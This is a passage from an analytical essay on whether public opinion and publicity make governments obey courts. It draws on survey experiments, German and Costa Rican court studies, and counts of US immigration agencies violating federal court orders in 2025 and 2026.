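Other differences may also matter. Driscoll and Nelson collected their data in 2019 and 2021, while Montgomery and colleagues wrote their articles after *Dobbs*, when many Democrats were angry with the Court. Pandemic rules also divided people somewhat differently from rulings on abortion or electoral districts. The main experiment on senators used a nationally representative sample, but the Prolific respondents were volunteers from an online pool.

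A single experiment could settle much of this by naming one president, randomly varying whether he obeyed a ruling, and separately varying whether people first read his complaints about the judges. If his supporters still preferred him to obey after reading the complaints, the complaints would have weakened the penalty for defiance, but if they preferred him to defy the Court, defiance would have increased their support for him.

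The evidence so far suggests that voters impose a modest penalty on officials who defy courts. That penalty depends heavily on a loyal minority, and a trusted leader can reduce it. The claim that defiance wins votes has less support, because Montgomery and colleagues lacked the comparison needed to show it.

### General principles and particular cases

Polls that ask about obedience in general suggest a much stronger consensus than the experiments do. A September poll by Marquette Law School (2025) found that 84 percent of Americans thought a president must obey the Supreme Court. Somewhat fewer, 64 percent, said that a president has no more authority to ignore federal district court orders than Supreme Court rulings.

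Support for obeying courts falls when a question mentions a policy that people want. In *Public Opinion Won't Protect the Courts* (2025), an article for the legal website Lawfare, the political scientist Andrew O'Donohue compared two polling results. When pollsters asked about the principle, 82 percent of adults said the president should obey federal court rulings even if he disagrees with them. Yet 40 percent overall, and 76 percent of Republicans, agreed that Trump should keep deporting people despite a court order to stop.

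If the same people answered both questions, at least 22 percent of adults must have supported both obedience in general and disobedience over deportations. Some of them may have read the second question as mainly about deportation. Others may agree with almost any statement a pollster reads out. But in a real dispute, voters would also be considering a policy and a court order at the same time, so the second question is probably a better guide to how they would react.

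The national figure of 40 percent also matters less than the figure for Republicans, since theirs are the votes Trump could lose. If three quarters of Republicans want the deportations to continue, he may lose more support by obeying the order than by ignoring it.

Support for the principle that a president must obey the Supreme Court seems to depend partly on who is in office. Minnesota Lawyer (2025) reported Marquette's poll results from December 2024, when Biden was president, and May 2025, when Trump was. The share of Democrats who agreed with the principle rose from 79 to 93 percent. The share of Republicans barely changed, from 79 to 78 percent, so there was no sign that they abandoned the principle once it restricted their own president.

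Questions about judges from the other party produced a clearer split between the parties. Polarization Research Lab's *Divergence in support for ignoring out party court decisions* reports that Republican support for ignoring such judges' orders roughly doubled, reaching as much as 25 to 30 percent among Republicans who identify with Trump's MAGA movement. The group's longer report, *Partisan Animosity and America*, dates the split to January 2025 and adds that most people still opposed ignoring these decisions. Even the MAGA figure is far below the 76 percent of Republicans who wanted deportations to continue. The surveys differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but mentioning a popular policy may weaken support for obedience more than mentioning a judge's party does.

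Many Republicans may have no settled opinion on whether Trump should respect court rulings. In *Americans Agree*, a poll by States United, a group that works on democracy and elections, 23 percent of Republicans neither agreed nor disagreed that he should. The pollsters thought these people might decide case by case, depending on the facts and on what leaders told them. Agreement was no higher among respondents who saw a reminder that checks and balances exist to stop any branch from becoming too powerful, perhaps because most people already knew why courts matter and disagreed about something else.

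This general support has not obviously declined. States United's *Americans Continue to Agree*, a later poll with YouGov, again found that majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans favour respecting court rulings. Fewer Republicans disagreed than a year earlier.

In a March 2026 poll by the survey firm Verasight, 55 percent said they would be unlikely to vote for a politician who defied a court, well below the 84 percent who told Marquette that a president must obey. The gap would make sense if some people think defiance is wrong but not serious enough to change their vote. The 55 percent figure probably overstates how many votes a politician would lose by defying a court, since many of these people would have voted against the politician anyway.

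Suppose a president has the support of half the voters. All of his opponents and a tenth of his supporters say they would be unlikely to vote for him if he defied a court. The poll would show exactly 55 percent, but he would stand to lose only 5 percent of the electorate. If all of those supporters stayed home, he would lose the election 45 to 50. If half of them voted for him after all and the rest stayed home, he would still lose, 47.5 to 50. In a country divided this evenly, a small penalty can decide an election, but a president who started with 60 percent could lose a tenth of his supporters and still win.

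In September 2025, Marquette asked people whether the Supreme Court was going out of its way to avoid a ruling that Trump might refuse to obey. Those who thought the justices were mainly motivated by politics were more likely to say yes than those who thought the justices mainly followed the law. The figures were 46 and 21 percent among Republicans, and 85 and 70 percent among Democrats.

Marquette Law School (2026) found in May that 80 percent of Democrats and 60 percent of independents still thought the Court was avoiding ruling against Trump, while 67 percent of Republicans thought it was not. Whether or not it is accurate, this belief may affect how much voters punish defiance, because Driscoll, Krehbiel and Nelson found that people respond to courts they regard as independent. A court that avoids difficult cases to preserve its authority could lose some of it if the public interprets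 caution as fear. So far, however, the belief that the Court is avoiding ruling against Trump is least common among Republicans, whose reaction matters most to him.

### From survey answers to lost votes

Respondents could punish an invented senator without living under the other party's policies. Driscoll and Nelson included some competing issues in their conjoint experiment, and the penalty for defying a court became small. They warned that their estimates might still be too high, because survey experiments can exaggerate effects.

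Some evidence from real elections agrees with the experiments' finding that the penalty for defying a court depends on the court's standing. Jay Krehbiel's *Do Voters Punish Noncompliance with High Courts?* (2021), as summarised by Montgomery and colleagues, examined governments in more than seventy countries. It found that voters were more likely to punish a government for disobeying a court in countries with an established norm of respecting judges.

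The governments that defy courts may be the ones with the least to fear from voters. If so, a study of their election results would underestimate the penalty that deters other governments from defying courts.

Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decides who defies the court. But the researcher also chooses the dispute, whereas a real politician can choose one that suits him. O'Donohue uses the term "court-baiting" for a strategy in which a leader adopts a popular policy that is probably illegal, waits for judges to block it, and accuses them of obstructing the people. In his account, Andrés Manuel López Obrador did this in Mexico over military control of the National Guard, and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan did it in Turkey over a policy that expanded the rights of Muslim women. An average penalty from several invented disputes would overstate the penalty such leaders could expect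 from voters.

Popular leaders may also change what people are willing to accept. In 2018, 83 percent of Salvadorans said that a president would not be justified in dissolving the country's highest court, even in very difficult times. President Nayib Bukele dismissed all the judges of the Constitutional Court in 2021, and O'Donohue reports that over 70 percent of citizens supported him. If the surveys are representative, more than half of Salvadorans opposed dissolving the court in principle but supported the dismissals, even if the other 17 percent all supported them too. This is an extreme case, because Bukele did more than ignore a ruling, but it shows that people's stated principles can be a poor guide to how they react when a leader acts against a court.

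O'Donohue thinks organised action protects courts better than public opinion does. When Benjamin Netanyahu's government tried to weaken Israel's judiciary in 2023, unions, technology executives and law firms joined the opposition, and military reservists threatened not to serve. The defence minister eventually called for suspending the plan. Officials who defy courts can lose cooperation as well as votes, and a minority can withdraw its cooperation without winning an election. A survey about voting would not measure this threat, so it could make a court look weaker than it is.

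Experiments also usually test a single act of defiance. Krehbiel told Grossmann that nobody knows whether ignoring one district judge would anger enough people, or whether it would take repeated defiance or defiance of the Supreme Court. If a government kept defying courts, some voters might excuse the first case as a misunderstanding and lose patience by the third, while others might stop paying attention.

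Perhaps the biggest difference from real politics is that experiments tell participants plainly that the government ignored the court. A real government will often deny it. It may say that it is complying with a narrower reading of the order, needs more time, or is now acting under a different law. Nelson said that he and his colleagues struggled to keep track of all the district court rulings in early 2025, even though following them was part of their job.

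Voters can form an opinion without following every case. Most Americans already thought in April 2025 that Trump did not usually obey the courts, according to Navigator Research's *A Majority of Americans Believe that Trump Does Not Usually Follow Court Orders* (2025). But this general impression may mostly reflect what people think of the president. A supporter would have to share it before it could change their vote, and supporters are inclined to believe his denials.

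In terms of the simplified game, these experiments set *p*, the chance that voters learn of the disobedience, to 1 and estimate *c*. If a candidate loses 4 percentage points among voters who know about his defiance, but only a quarter of voters accept that it happened, his average loss is 1 point. The loss would be smaller if most of that quarter already opposed him.

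## Court records on publicity and compliance

The experiments do not settle how much publicity matters in real disputes. If courts' power to be obeyed comes from public support, governments should obey more often, and judges should be bolder, where voters are likely to notice defiance.

Court records can test whether public support and transparency lead governments to obey courts, but counting obeyed rulings is a poor test because cautious judges avoid rulings that a government would ignore. To get around this selection problem, researchers have studied what judges decide instead of how governments respond, or compared similar orders from before and after a court began to publicise compliance.

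A German pension case shows how little court records can reveal about compliance. In 1980 the Constitutional Court held that the tax treatment of civil servants' pensions violated the guarantee of equality. Obeying would have been expensive, so the government set up a committee, pointed to the subject's complexity and passed no new law for some twelve years. When civil servants complained again, the Court called the delay "not unreasonable" and dismissed the case. Krehbiel (2016), in *Institutions and the Performance of Liberal Democracy*, suggested that by then the judges lacked the will or the political capital to insist. A researcher looking for defiance in the files would find none, and the last entry would be a win for the government.

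### Vanberg's German cases

Vanberg looked at whether the German court struck down the law in front of it, so his test does not depend on counting compliance. If judges hold back when voters are unlikely to notice evasion, their caution appears as upheld laws in this kind of data.

*Transparency and Judicial Deference*, a chapter of a book on Germany, uses stand-ins for the chance that voters would have noticed an evasion, since nobody can observe that chance directly. Its data run from 1983 to 1995. One stand-in is the subject of the case. The chapter classes taxes, budgets, economic regulation, social insurance, civil service pay and party finance as complex, and family law, individual rights, asylum, conscription, judicial procedure and disputes between institutions as simple. A voter can tell whether the army is still drafting people the court has exempted, but can hardly tell whether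 a new pension formula satisfies a ruling. The chapter also uses public hearings and briefs filed by outside groups. Both suggest a wider audience, and the chapter reasons that transparency is generally higher in cases that attract more public attention.

As the theory predicted, the court was more willing to rule against the majority in cases the public could follow. Vanberg concluded that transparency, public opinion and the majority's own interests all strongly influence judges' decisions.

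Judges may also leave tax laws alone because they find nothing unconstitutional in them, since constitutions usually cover individual rights more fully than tax rates. Vanberg tried to allow for this by taking account of what lower courts had said about each law. Majorities can also bias the comparison by dropping doubtful laws before anyone sues. They should do this most where transparency is high, which would leave fewer bad laws to annul there and make his estimates too low.

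A later result is less favourable. Krehbiel combined Vanberg's cases with newer ones, for a total of 613 decisions up to 2013, and found no relationship between the complexity of the subject and the chance of annulment. His estimate was close to zero, though the margin of error allows a difference of about nine percentage points in either direction. The estimate may exclude part of the effect, because his equation also included public hearings, which the court holds more often in simple cases. Any influence that simplicity has through hearings would therefore not appear. Gibson's 1989 analysis of fairness and loyalty had the same problem.

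Vanberg also interviewed German judges and legislators. The legislators' remarks bear on whether politicians expect to be punished, which no court record can show. A member of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, told him that "in a confrontation, the broad public would stand behind the court". Vanberg also quoted a member's warning that in a serious confrontation "one could easily get a bloody nose".

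These politicians seem to have judged the public correctly. In 1993, 73 percent of Germans trusted the court and 44 percent trusted the Bundestag. In a 2011 survey, 80 percent trusted the court and 16 percent trusted political parties. But both remarks are about open confrontation with the court. A politician who fears losing that fight may still expect to get away with quietly redrafting a law, as the parties did over their own funding.

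### Public hearings

Courts can influence how much attention a case gets. Krehbiel looked at 40 high courts and found that 27 have wide discretion over whether to hold a public hearing in constitutional cases. These include Germany's court and also Russia's, which has struggled to assert itself, so the power to hold hearings is not enough to make a court strong. A German hearing usually takes a full day, and reporters can attend but may record only the opening remarks. Hearings were optional in all of the 613 cases, and the German judges held one in 18 percent of them.

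Krehbiel argued that judges save hearings for cases where they fear disobedience and where publicity would help. He treated a government brief defending the challenged law as a sign that the government might disobey. Filing a brief takes effort and publicly commits the government to its position, but a government can defend a law vigorously and still accept defeat.

| What the court did | Comparison | Estimated chance |
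|---|---|---|
| Held a hearing | Government defended the law / did not | 17% / 6% |
| Held a hearing, where the government defended the law | Simple subject / complex subject | 25% / 12% |
| Held a hearing, where the government defended the law | Citizen's complaint / other proceeding | 24% / 11% |
| Struck down a law the government defended | After a hearing / without one | 58% / 35% |

The middle rows suggest when the court prefers to skip a hearing. A day's hearing on the tax code takes up the judges' time and probably teaches the public very little. A complaint from an ordinary citizen, unlike a lower court's technical question, gives reporters a person to write about.

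The last row is harder to interpret. Krehbiel's theory is that a hearing makes it safer for judges to strike down a law. But judges may also hold hearings when they think a constitutional objection is serious, and serious objections succeed more often. The 127 cases in which the government did not defend its law could help separate these explanations. Judges had little reason to fear disobedience in those cases, so if Krehbiel is right, hearings should have no connection with annulment there. He found no statistically significant connection, but his figures imply only about ten hearings in those cases, far too few for a reliable test. In the raw data, the odds of annulment were 3.9 times as high with a hearing as without one, compared with 2.3 times where the government defended its law. These figures give no reason to think the pattern is specific to cases with a risk of disobedience.

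Krehbiel also checked whether hearings bring publicity. In 231 cases from 2000 to 2013, decisions that followed a hearing got about 90 percent more news articles than other decisions. Those cases may have been more newsworthy from the start, so he compared coverage before the court had announced any hearing and found no significant difference. This is weak evidence that the cases were equally newsworthy, because they averaged only about a quarter of an article each at that stage. He estimated that cases that later had hearings got some 140 percent more early coverage, a larger gap than the one after the decision, but there were too few articles for the difference to be significant.

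A bigger gap between this evidence and the theory is that voters learn from news about a ruling that the government lost, but to punish evasion they have to learn what it did afterwards. That news may come years later and in a different part of the newspaper. The party finance ruling came in 1992, and the law that evaded it came in 1994. Coverage of the ruling probably helps, because reporters who know about the ruling can recognise the evasion, but this coverage isn't the transparency that Vanberg's model requires.

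Judges may also be able to time their decisions for publicity. Krehbiel found some evidence that decisions get more coverage in the months before a national election, and that the German court is more likely to strike down laws then. The court was more likely to do so only when the government had shown that it cared about the law and the election came at the end of a normal term. Judges can't plan for an early election, so the lack of an increase before early elections fits the idea that they time their decisions deliberately. But early elections are rare in Germany, so this difference could easily be chance.

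### Press releases and vague rulings

Krehbiel built partly on research by the political scientist Jeffrey Staton, who studied the public relations of Mexico's Supreme Court. Vanberg had mostly treated transparency as a condition judges face. Staton argued that judges can increase transparency themselves, for instance with press releases, and so improve their chances of being obeyed.

If a court chooses which rulings to promote, it creates another selection problem. Comparing compliance with promoted rulings and the others cannot show how much publicity helps unless we also know why the court promoted them. The court might promote the rulings that officials are most likely to resist, and compliance with those could be worse than with the others even if every press release helped. Or it might promote rulings it expects officials to obey, which would make publicity seem effective even if it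 had changed nothing.

In *Give them the word, they sharpen the sword*, the University of Mannheim political scientists Engst, Grundmanns and Gschwend looked at when the German court explains its decisions to the press. They scored the legal reasoning in 202 decisions from 2009 to 2017 with a standard readability formula, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives lower scores to texts with long sentences and long words. The rulings averaged 27, and the press releases were only slightly easier to read, at 33.

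The court issued a press release for 171 of the 202 decisions, and was more likely to do so when the ruling was hard to read. The estimated chance was about 70 percent for a ruling with a readability score of 40 and about 95 percent for one with a score of 20, where a lower score means harder text. The court therefore seems to hold hearings when the public can follow the subject and to issue press releases when the ruling needs explaining.

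The researchers found newspaper coverage of only 73 of the 202 decisions, even though the court is one of the world's best-known constitutional courts. The counts imply that newspapers covered 42 percent of decisions with a press release and just 2 of the 31 without one, although the court presumably skips the press release when a case is dull. Krehbiel counted an average of five articles per decision, but he included press agencies and a somewhat different set of cases. The two counts differ so much that it is unclear how visible an ordinary German ruling is.

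Engst and colleagues expected clear press releases to get more coverage, but reported that they got less. They suggested that journalists may explain a case themselves when the court's summary is hard to follow. It may also be that important rulings attract more coverage and are harder to summarise. The finding is weak evidence, because the estimated effect of a clear press release depends on how readable the ruling is, and at one point the researchers treat the same estimate as support for their original expectation.

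They also considered when a court would prefer to avoid publicity. A very popular government can lose a few points in the polls without much harm, so publicizing a dispute with it may achieve nothing. In their data, the odds of a press release fell by about a quarter for every ten points of additional support for the governing parties. This evidence is weak because the estimate is small relative to its margin of error.

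The simplified game shows why silence can be sensible. Suppose a government would gain 12 by evading a ruling and lose 10 if voters found out. It will evade the ruling even if discovery is certain, so publicity cannot change what it does. Publicity would, however, ensure that everyone sees the court being ignored, which may encourage other officials to do the same.

Judges who expect a government to disobey a ruling can also word it vaguely, which makes disobedience harder to show. Staton and Vanberg proposed this explanation of vague rulings in 2008. In *No Public, No Power*, Sternberg (2019) tested it on Germany's constitutional court and the less popular French Constitutional Council, using software to measure the share of vague language in each decision. Sternberg concluded that courts adapt their wording to the risk of disobedience and to their own public standing, either to put pressure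 on a government or to hide its likely disobedience.

Unlike counting compliance, measuring the wording shows when judges may have asked for very little. But the French and German courts differ in much more than popularity, including their legal traditions and writing styles, so a difference between them is weak evidence about the effects of public support.

### Monitoring in Costa Rica

The German studies mainly examine how judges anticipate what officials will do. None of them measured whether more publicity made governments obey. Research on Costa Rica comes closer to measuring this, because the court there tracked what happened to its orders.

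*Sala IV rulings not being enforced* (The Tico Times, 2011) reported that officials were failing to enforce the rulings of Sala IV, the Constitutional Chamber of Costa Rica's Supreme Court. The court handles many everyday complaints about public services. The article opens with one from Eduardo Vargas, who used a wheelchair and wanted to visit museums without asking for help. He sued in November 2006, and the following March the court ordered the culture ministry to make every museum under its control accessible.

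South Africa's government carried out all the politically controversial rulings of its court's first decade, a better record of compliance than Costa Rica's. This doesn't show that the Costa Rican court was weaker, because the South African judges sometimes avoided confronting the government. A court that handles as many routine complaints as Costa Rica's has less opportunity to avoid conflicts with the government, and some of its orders may go to offices that are short of money or badly run. Its record will therefore include failures that a more cautious court would not have risked.

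The court announced at a press conference that it was monitoring whether agencies complied with its orders. *A Public Strategy for Compliance Monitoring*, by Gauri, Staton and Vargas Cullell, used the court's data to compare orders from just before the announcement with orders from just after it. It found that agencies carried out the later orders roughly two months sooner.

Comparing orders from before and after the announcement is a good way to handle the selection problem. The same judges were issuing the same kinds of order in both periods, so the two groups should have been about equally hard to obey. The judges could have held back some orders until after the press conference, but with so many routine cases this seems unlikely to explain much. Agencies also had not yet carried out many of the earlier orders when the court made its announcement. If the news made them hurry with those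 too, the comparison understates the effect of publicity.

The result is the best evidence here that officials act differently when they are watched, and it comes from cases that almost nobody was following. But it doesn't establish that they feared voters, since an agency head may have worried about a bad headline, an angry minister or further trouble from the judges. In the simplified game, the finding supports the claim that raising *p* improves compliance, but it doesn't show who imposes the cost *c*.

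It also concerns disputes in which the government had fairly little to lose. An agency that has not built a ramp may have forgotten about it or spent the money elsewhere, and a reminder that somebody is keeping track could be enough to get it built. A president who has lost a case over his main policy does not need reminding, and his gain from evasion, *b*, is much larger. A two-month cut in delays to building ramps is therefore little guide to whether he would comply.

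Other courts have tried following up on their own rulings. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which hears cases against states in the Americas, monitors compliance partly through hearings, the subject of *Oversight Hearings, Stakeholder Engagement, and Compliance in the Inter-American Court*. Unlike the German hearings, these take place after the judgment, when a government may be stalling or doing less than the court ordered, so they direct attention to the conduct that voters would need to know about.

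Publishing compliance figures could eventually make them less informative. Once the press reports a percentage every year, it affects the reputation of judges as well as agencies, and a court can raise it by issuing orders that officials find easy to follow. Costa Rica's before-and-after comparison largely avoids this problem because it covers a short period around one announcement. A rise in the published rate over ten years would be much harder to interpret, since agencies might have become more obedient or judges less demanding.

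## High stated support and repeated violations: the United States in 2025 and 2026

American federal courts do not track whether officials carry out their orders, as Costa Rica's court did, so judges, journalists and researchers compiled their own lists as complaints of disobedience multiplied under the second Trump administration. They found hundreds of violated orders, though about four fifths of American adults say the president should obey federal court rulings even if he disagrees with them.

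### Counting the violations

Many of the violations happened in Minnesota, where the administration sent 3,000 agents of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that detains and deports immigrants. Detainees filed habeas corpus petitions, which ask a judge to decide whether a detention is lawful.

Chief Judge Patrick Schiltz of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota described one of these cases in his *Supplemental Order* (2026). A man whom court papers call Juan T.R. filed a petition on 8 January. The government missed its deadline to answer, so Schiltz ordered it to give him a bond hearing within seven days or release him, and it did neither. Schiltz then ordered the acting director of ICE to appear in person, but offered to cancel that appearance if ICE released Juan T.R., which it did.

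On 28 January Schiltz published a list of 96 orders that ICE had violated in 74 cases, and warned that busy judges had compiled it hurriedly. Daniel Rosen, the U.S. Attorney who represents the government in Minnesota, replied that the list was badly wrong. His office had checked the first twelve cases, one of them a duplicate, and he said that six of the remaining eleven involved no violation. Schiltz had each judge review the cases again and his own clerks check the results. They found that the list had overcounted some violations and missed others, and the corrected list had 97 orders in 66 cases. If Rosen's sample had been representative, about 40 of the 74 cases would have been removed, but the total fell by only 8.

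Schiltz added a second list of 113 orders in 77 other cases, bringing the total to 210 orders in 143 cases. Most of the orders on the second list were violated after he published the first. The judges were checking their own work, but they named the cases, so the government could dispute any of them.

Other counts cover the whole country. *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation* (2025), a study by the legal website Just Security, is named for judges' usual assumption that officials act lawfully and in good faith, which several judges said they could no longer take for granted. The fourth edition, from March 2026, lists 34 cases of noncompliance, on subjects including foreign aid, food assistance and the use of the National Guard. By June, a companion tracker listed at least 740 more in immigration detention cases.

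Just Security counts a case only if a judge expressly found noncompliance, so strong evidence of it in the record is not enough. It left out a dispute over legal services for unaccompanied children, in which the judge demanded compliance reports and warned of contempt but never found a violation. This rule makes the count conservative, though some of the 34 cases look weaker than others. In one, a judge was "profoundly concerned" that officers in Chicago were not following an order on the use of force, which sounds more like a warning than a finding.

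Thanawala (2026), in *Trump flouts lower court rulings in unprecedented display of executive power*, reported on an Associated Press review of policy lawsuits. In the administration's first 15 months, district judges found violations in at least 31 lawsuits, about one in eight of those in which courts had at least temporarily blocked its actions. An earlier Washington Post count found noncompliance in 57 of 165 adverse rulings, or about 35 percent, according to NationofChange's *Trump administration defies one in three court orders, undermining rule of law* (2025). The Post also included cases in which officials misrepresented facts or found procedural ways around a ruling, so the lower AP figure doesn't mean that the government became more obedient.

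The violations also vary widely in seriousness. In *Three Hundred Habeas Cases in Which the Government Has Defied Court Orders*, Pompilio and Wittes (2026) sorted the immigration detention cases they found by type. A case can appear in more than one row of the table.

| What the government did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Filed a required document late or not at all | 143 |
| Failed to release a detainee on time | 110 |
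| Attached conditions to a release that the order did not allow | 50 |
| Moved a detainee out of the district despite an order | 49 |
| Failed to return a detainee's property | 49 |
| Failed to bring a detainee back to the district | 36 |
| Failed to hand over evidence | 33 |
| Failed to hold a bond hearing | 30 |
| Deported a detainee despite an order | 8 |

Some of the late documents arrived within an hour or a day. Some of the late releases may have been on time, because Pompilio's *Tracking Government Non-Compliance in Habeas Corpus Cases* lists a case in that row if the government failed to confirm a release and nothing else shows that it took place. But some detainees spent days or weeks in custody after a judge had ordered ICE to free them.

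None of these sources gives a compliance rate for detention orders, because nobody has counted all the orders. NationofChange's *Federal courts rebuke thousands of ICE detentions as habeas filings surge nationwide* (2026) reported more than 20,200 habeas petitions by February 2026 and at least 4,421 rulings in four months that a detention was unlawful. Several hundred violations could be a fairly small share of all the orders. But the lists of violations are also incomplete. Nearly two thirds of Pompilio and Wittes's 300 cases came from Minnesota and 57 from New Jersey, partly because Schiltz had published his list and a New Jersey judge had made the government report its own violations. Lawfare, which hosts their tracker, later found more cases after searching just five districts.

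### The government's explanations

Government lawyers often blamed the violations on the number of cases. The Daily Beast's *Trump Judge Condemns ICE Over ‘Unimaginable’ Failures* reports that immigration-related habeas petitions rose from 66 in January 2025 to 6,621 in January 2026, so the overload was real. Judges disagreed with the government that it excused the violations.

*Minnesota judge holds federal attorney in civil contempt* (Cole and Sneed, 2026) describes a case in which Judge Laura Provinzino ordered ICE to release a Mexican man in Minnesota with all his belongings. ICE released him in Texas without his identity documents. Matthew Isihara, a military lawyer who had come to help the understaffed Justice Department team, said the case had been overlooked. Provinzino called the understaffing "a problem of its own making" and ordered Isihara to pay $500 for each day the documents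 were missing. Schiltz was more sympathetic to the lawyers, some of whom had resigned, and blamed the officials who sent thousands of agents without preparing for the resulting lawsuits.

The Justice Department instead blamed the judges, saying in a statement quoted in Reader Supported News' *How ICE Defies Judges’ Orders to Release Detainees, Step by Step* that there would be no overwhelming caseload if "rogue judges" followed the law. However, ProPublica cited a Politico analysis in which more than 300 judges had ruled against the administration's new detention policies and only 14 had upheld them. The government kept detaining people under policies that most judges who ruled on them considered unlawful, so it could expect many petitions. In the simplified game, the arrests it could make by not waiting for enough lawyers are part of *b*, its gain from disobedience.

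The government also often explained violations as errors. In September 2026 Judge Stephanie Gallagher, a Trump appointee, held the administration in contempt for deporting a 19-year-old asylum seeker to El Salvador. According to *Trump-appointed judge again holds admin in contempt over deportation* (Lotz, 2026), the deportation violated three court orders and was the second time the government had removed him. The government blamed "communication errors". Gallagher ordered it to bring him back if he wished to return.

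In December Judge Jason Pulliam, another Trump appointee, accepted a similar explanation. ICE had deported Pedro Mendez-Lainez to Honduras although Pulliam had ordered it to wait. Officials said they thought they could deport him because the immigration appeals board had rejected his appeal. The Daily Beast reports that Pulliam called the explanation "weak and self-serving" and said violations had reached "a nearly unimaginable level". But he accepted that officials had not meant to disobey, and he declined to pursue contempt. He would have lifted his order if the government had asked. He warned that if such mistakes continued, judges might eventually find that officials were knowingly ignoring them.

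Officials also argued about what an order required. In October 2026 Judge Charlotte Sweeney ordered ICE in Colorado to release Ramon Quintero Alvarez. Officers let him walk through the lobby into a public area, then arrested him again. International Business Times UK's *Judge Finds ICE in Contempt After Officers Rearrest Man* (2026) reports that Nichole Black, a local ICE official, believed this release satisfied the order. Her acting director testified that he had thought immediate rearrests could be lawful if officers needed to correct procedural problems.

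Sweeney rejected this reading in November and held Black and the government in contempt. Court filings identified 18 such rearrests in Colorado. According to Aspen Public Radio's *ICE ‘made a mockery of court orders’ in Colorado, federal judge says* (2026), immigration lawyers thought the true number was higher, because some detainees represent themselves.

The government's legal arguments did better in higher courts. In 15 of the 31 lawsuits in the AP review, a higher court allowed the underlying policy, limited what the district judge could do about the violation, or both. Will Chamberlain of the Article III Project, a conservative legal group, told Thanawala that officials were "generally complying, appealing and winning". But a successful appeal does not excuse earlier disobedience. Schiltz wrote that ICE must follow court orders "unless and until they are overturned or vacated" (quoted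 in Woodward, 2026, *Judges are struggling to hold ICE accountable for dozens of violations*).

### What judges can do about disobedience

When a person or an agency disobeys a court order, a judge can hold them in contempt. Judges use civil contempt to secure obedience or to compensate the victim, and criminal contempt to punish past disobedience. To secure obedience, a judge might impose a daily fine that ends when the person or agency complies.

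The U.S. Marshals Service enforces judges' orders, and federal prosecutors normally handle criminal contempt cases. Both are part of the executive branch, so courts may need its cooperation. If the government refuses to prosecute, a judge can appoint a private prosecutor. Judge James Boasberg planned to do so if necessary when he was investigating who was responsible for sending Venezuelans to a prison in El Salvador despite his order, according to Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE slow walks and fails to comply with court orders*. In April 2026 an appeals panel voted 2–1 to make him end the inquiry, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Continuing Saga of Chief Judge Boasberg’s Contempt of Court Inquiry*. The plaintiffs then asked the full appeals court to rehear the matter.

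Higher courts have long protected federal agencies from punishment. Parrillo (2018), in *The Endgame of Administrative Law*, examined thousands of judicial opinions and other court records on disobedience by federal agencies. He found that judges were willing to hold agencies and officials in contempt, but that higher courts blocked fines and imprisonment in all but a few minor instances. The Regulatory Review's *Achieving Agency Compliance* (2017) reports that he found more than 80 opinions in cases with a contempt finding, but only 12 cases in which judges tried to fine an agency.

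Under sovereign immunity, nobody can sue the federal government without its consent, and scholars and judges disagree about whether it has consented to pay contempt fines. Parrillo found that higher courts avoided settling the question by stopping individual sanctions without ruling that judges could never impose them, so officials could not be sure they would escape sanctions.

He concluded that contempt findings still deter officials substantially, though imperfectly, because they are shameful. He quoted a 1985 report that managers at the Environmental Protection Agency took the threat of contempt "quite seriously and personally, even though the threat is not real". Such shame can deter officials even without pressure from voters. In the simplified game, it is closer to *n*, how much breaking the law bothers those in charge, than to the public cost *c*. It should therefore work poorly on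 officials who think the judges are the ones breaking the law.

Judges mostly relied on threats in the detention cases. One judge ordered ICE to free a man with severe head injuries whom its officers were guarding in a hospital. When ICE missed the deadline to confirm his release, the judge threatened to begin contempt proceedings in one hour, and the government replied the same day. Pompilio and Wittes found that judges eventually got compliance in almost every case, usually without a contempt finding. But the cases generally ended once the government complied, and in most of them nobody identified the officials responsible.

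A threat of punishment that ends once the agency complies does little to prevent the next violation. If ICE ignores a release order for three days and then obeys a second one, it has gained three days of detention and usually lost nothing, even though the judge noticed the violation.

In August 2026 a federal judge in Louisiana went further and held a senior ICE official, Vernon Liggins, in contempt. According to The Lens' *Louisiana judge holds ICE official in contempt* (2026), Liggins had ordered agents to detain a man he knew ICE could not lawfully detain again without following certain steps. The judge ordered ICE to pay the man's legal fees and $180 for his lost time. In the Colorado case, Sweeney imposed no penalty because the acting director had promised under oath to stop the rearrests.

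Judges also have trouble telling whether an agency can't comply or won't. Parrillo (2019) found that this lack of information was the central problem in compliance disputes. Punishing an overloaded office may only make its work harder, but repeatedly granting extensions may reward deliberate delay.

### Obscure and prominent orders

On the public-support account, a government should be more willing to violate an obscure detention order than a famous Supreme Court ruling, since few voters will hear about a particular detainee. The AP and Lawfare counted violations of lower-court orders, so their figures do not show whether the government fully obeyed the Supreme Court rulings that seem the obvious comparison, those against President Trump's tariffs and his order on birthright citizenship.

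Even full compliance with those two rulings would be hard to attribute to publicity. A tariff ruling affects importers, who can see whether customs officers are still charging them and can afford to sue. A government that loses such a case may also be able to impose similar tariffs under another law, and so get much of what it wants without disobeying the court. ICE has no similar way to keep holding a person whom a judge has ordered it to free.

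One prominent Supreme Court ruling did meet resistance. The government admitted that it had unlawfully sent Kilmar Abrego Garcia to El Salvador, and on 10 April 2025 the Court upheld an order to "facilitate" his release from custody there. According to Just Security, when Judge Paula Xinis asked what steps the government was taking, its lawyers said they needed several days to review the Court's four-page order. The next day, the government's lawyer could not tell her where Abrego Garcia was. On 15 April she found that officials had "done nothing at all" and had tried to avoid the issue by redefining "facilitate". The government eventually brought him back.

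This was one of the best-known cases of Trump's second term, so voters could easily learn about the delay. Officials argued about the meaning of a word instead of announcing that they would ignore the Court. Publicity may have influenced that choice, which would fit the prediction that a government under scrutiny evades orders rather than openly defying them. But most Republicans wanted deportations to continue even against a court order, so Trump may have had little to lose among his own voters either way.

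Publicity did not stop the violations in Minnesota, either. Schiltz's January list got national attention, and ICE went on to violate many more orders in the following month. In Costa Rica, by contrast, agencies obeyed sooner after the court announced that it was monitoring them. Minnesota's judges may also have been issuing more orders, though, which would weaken the comparison. Rosen claimed that compliance had improved considerably, but Schiltz thought this was untrue. Schiltz's lists show that violations continued, but we can't tell whether the rate fell without the total number of orders.

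Overload probably explains many of the missed deadlines and late documents, but it is a poor explanation for violations that took extra work. For example, Liggins sent ten agents to a man's apartment, who got in by falsely telling him his ankle monitor was faulty, and officers in Colorado had to wait outside for people they had just released. The transfers are harder to classify. In one case, ICE moved a detainee out of Minnesota about four hours after a judge had forbidden it. ICE may have defied the order or received it too late.

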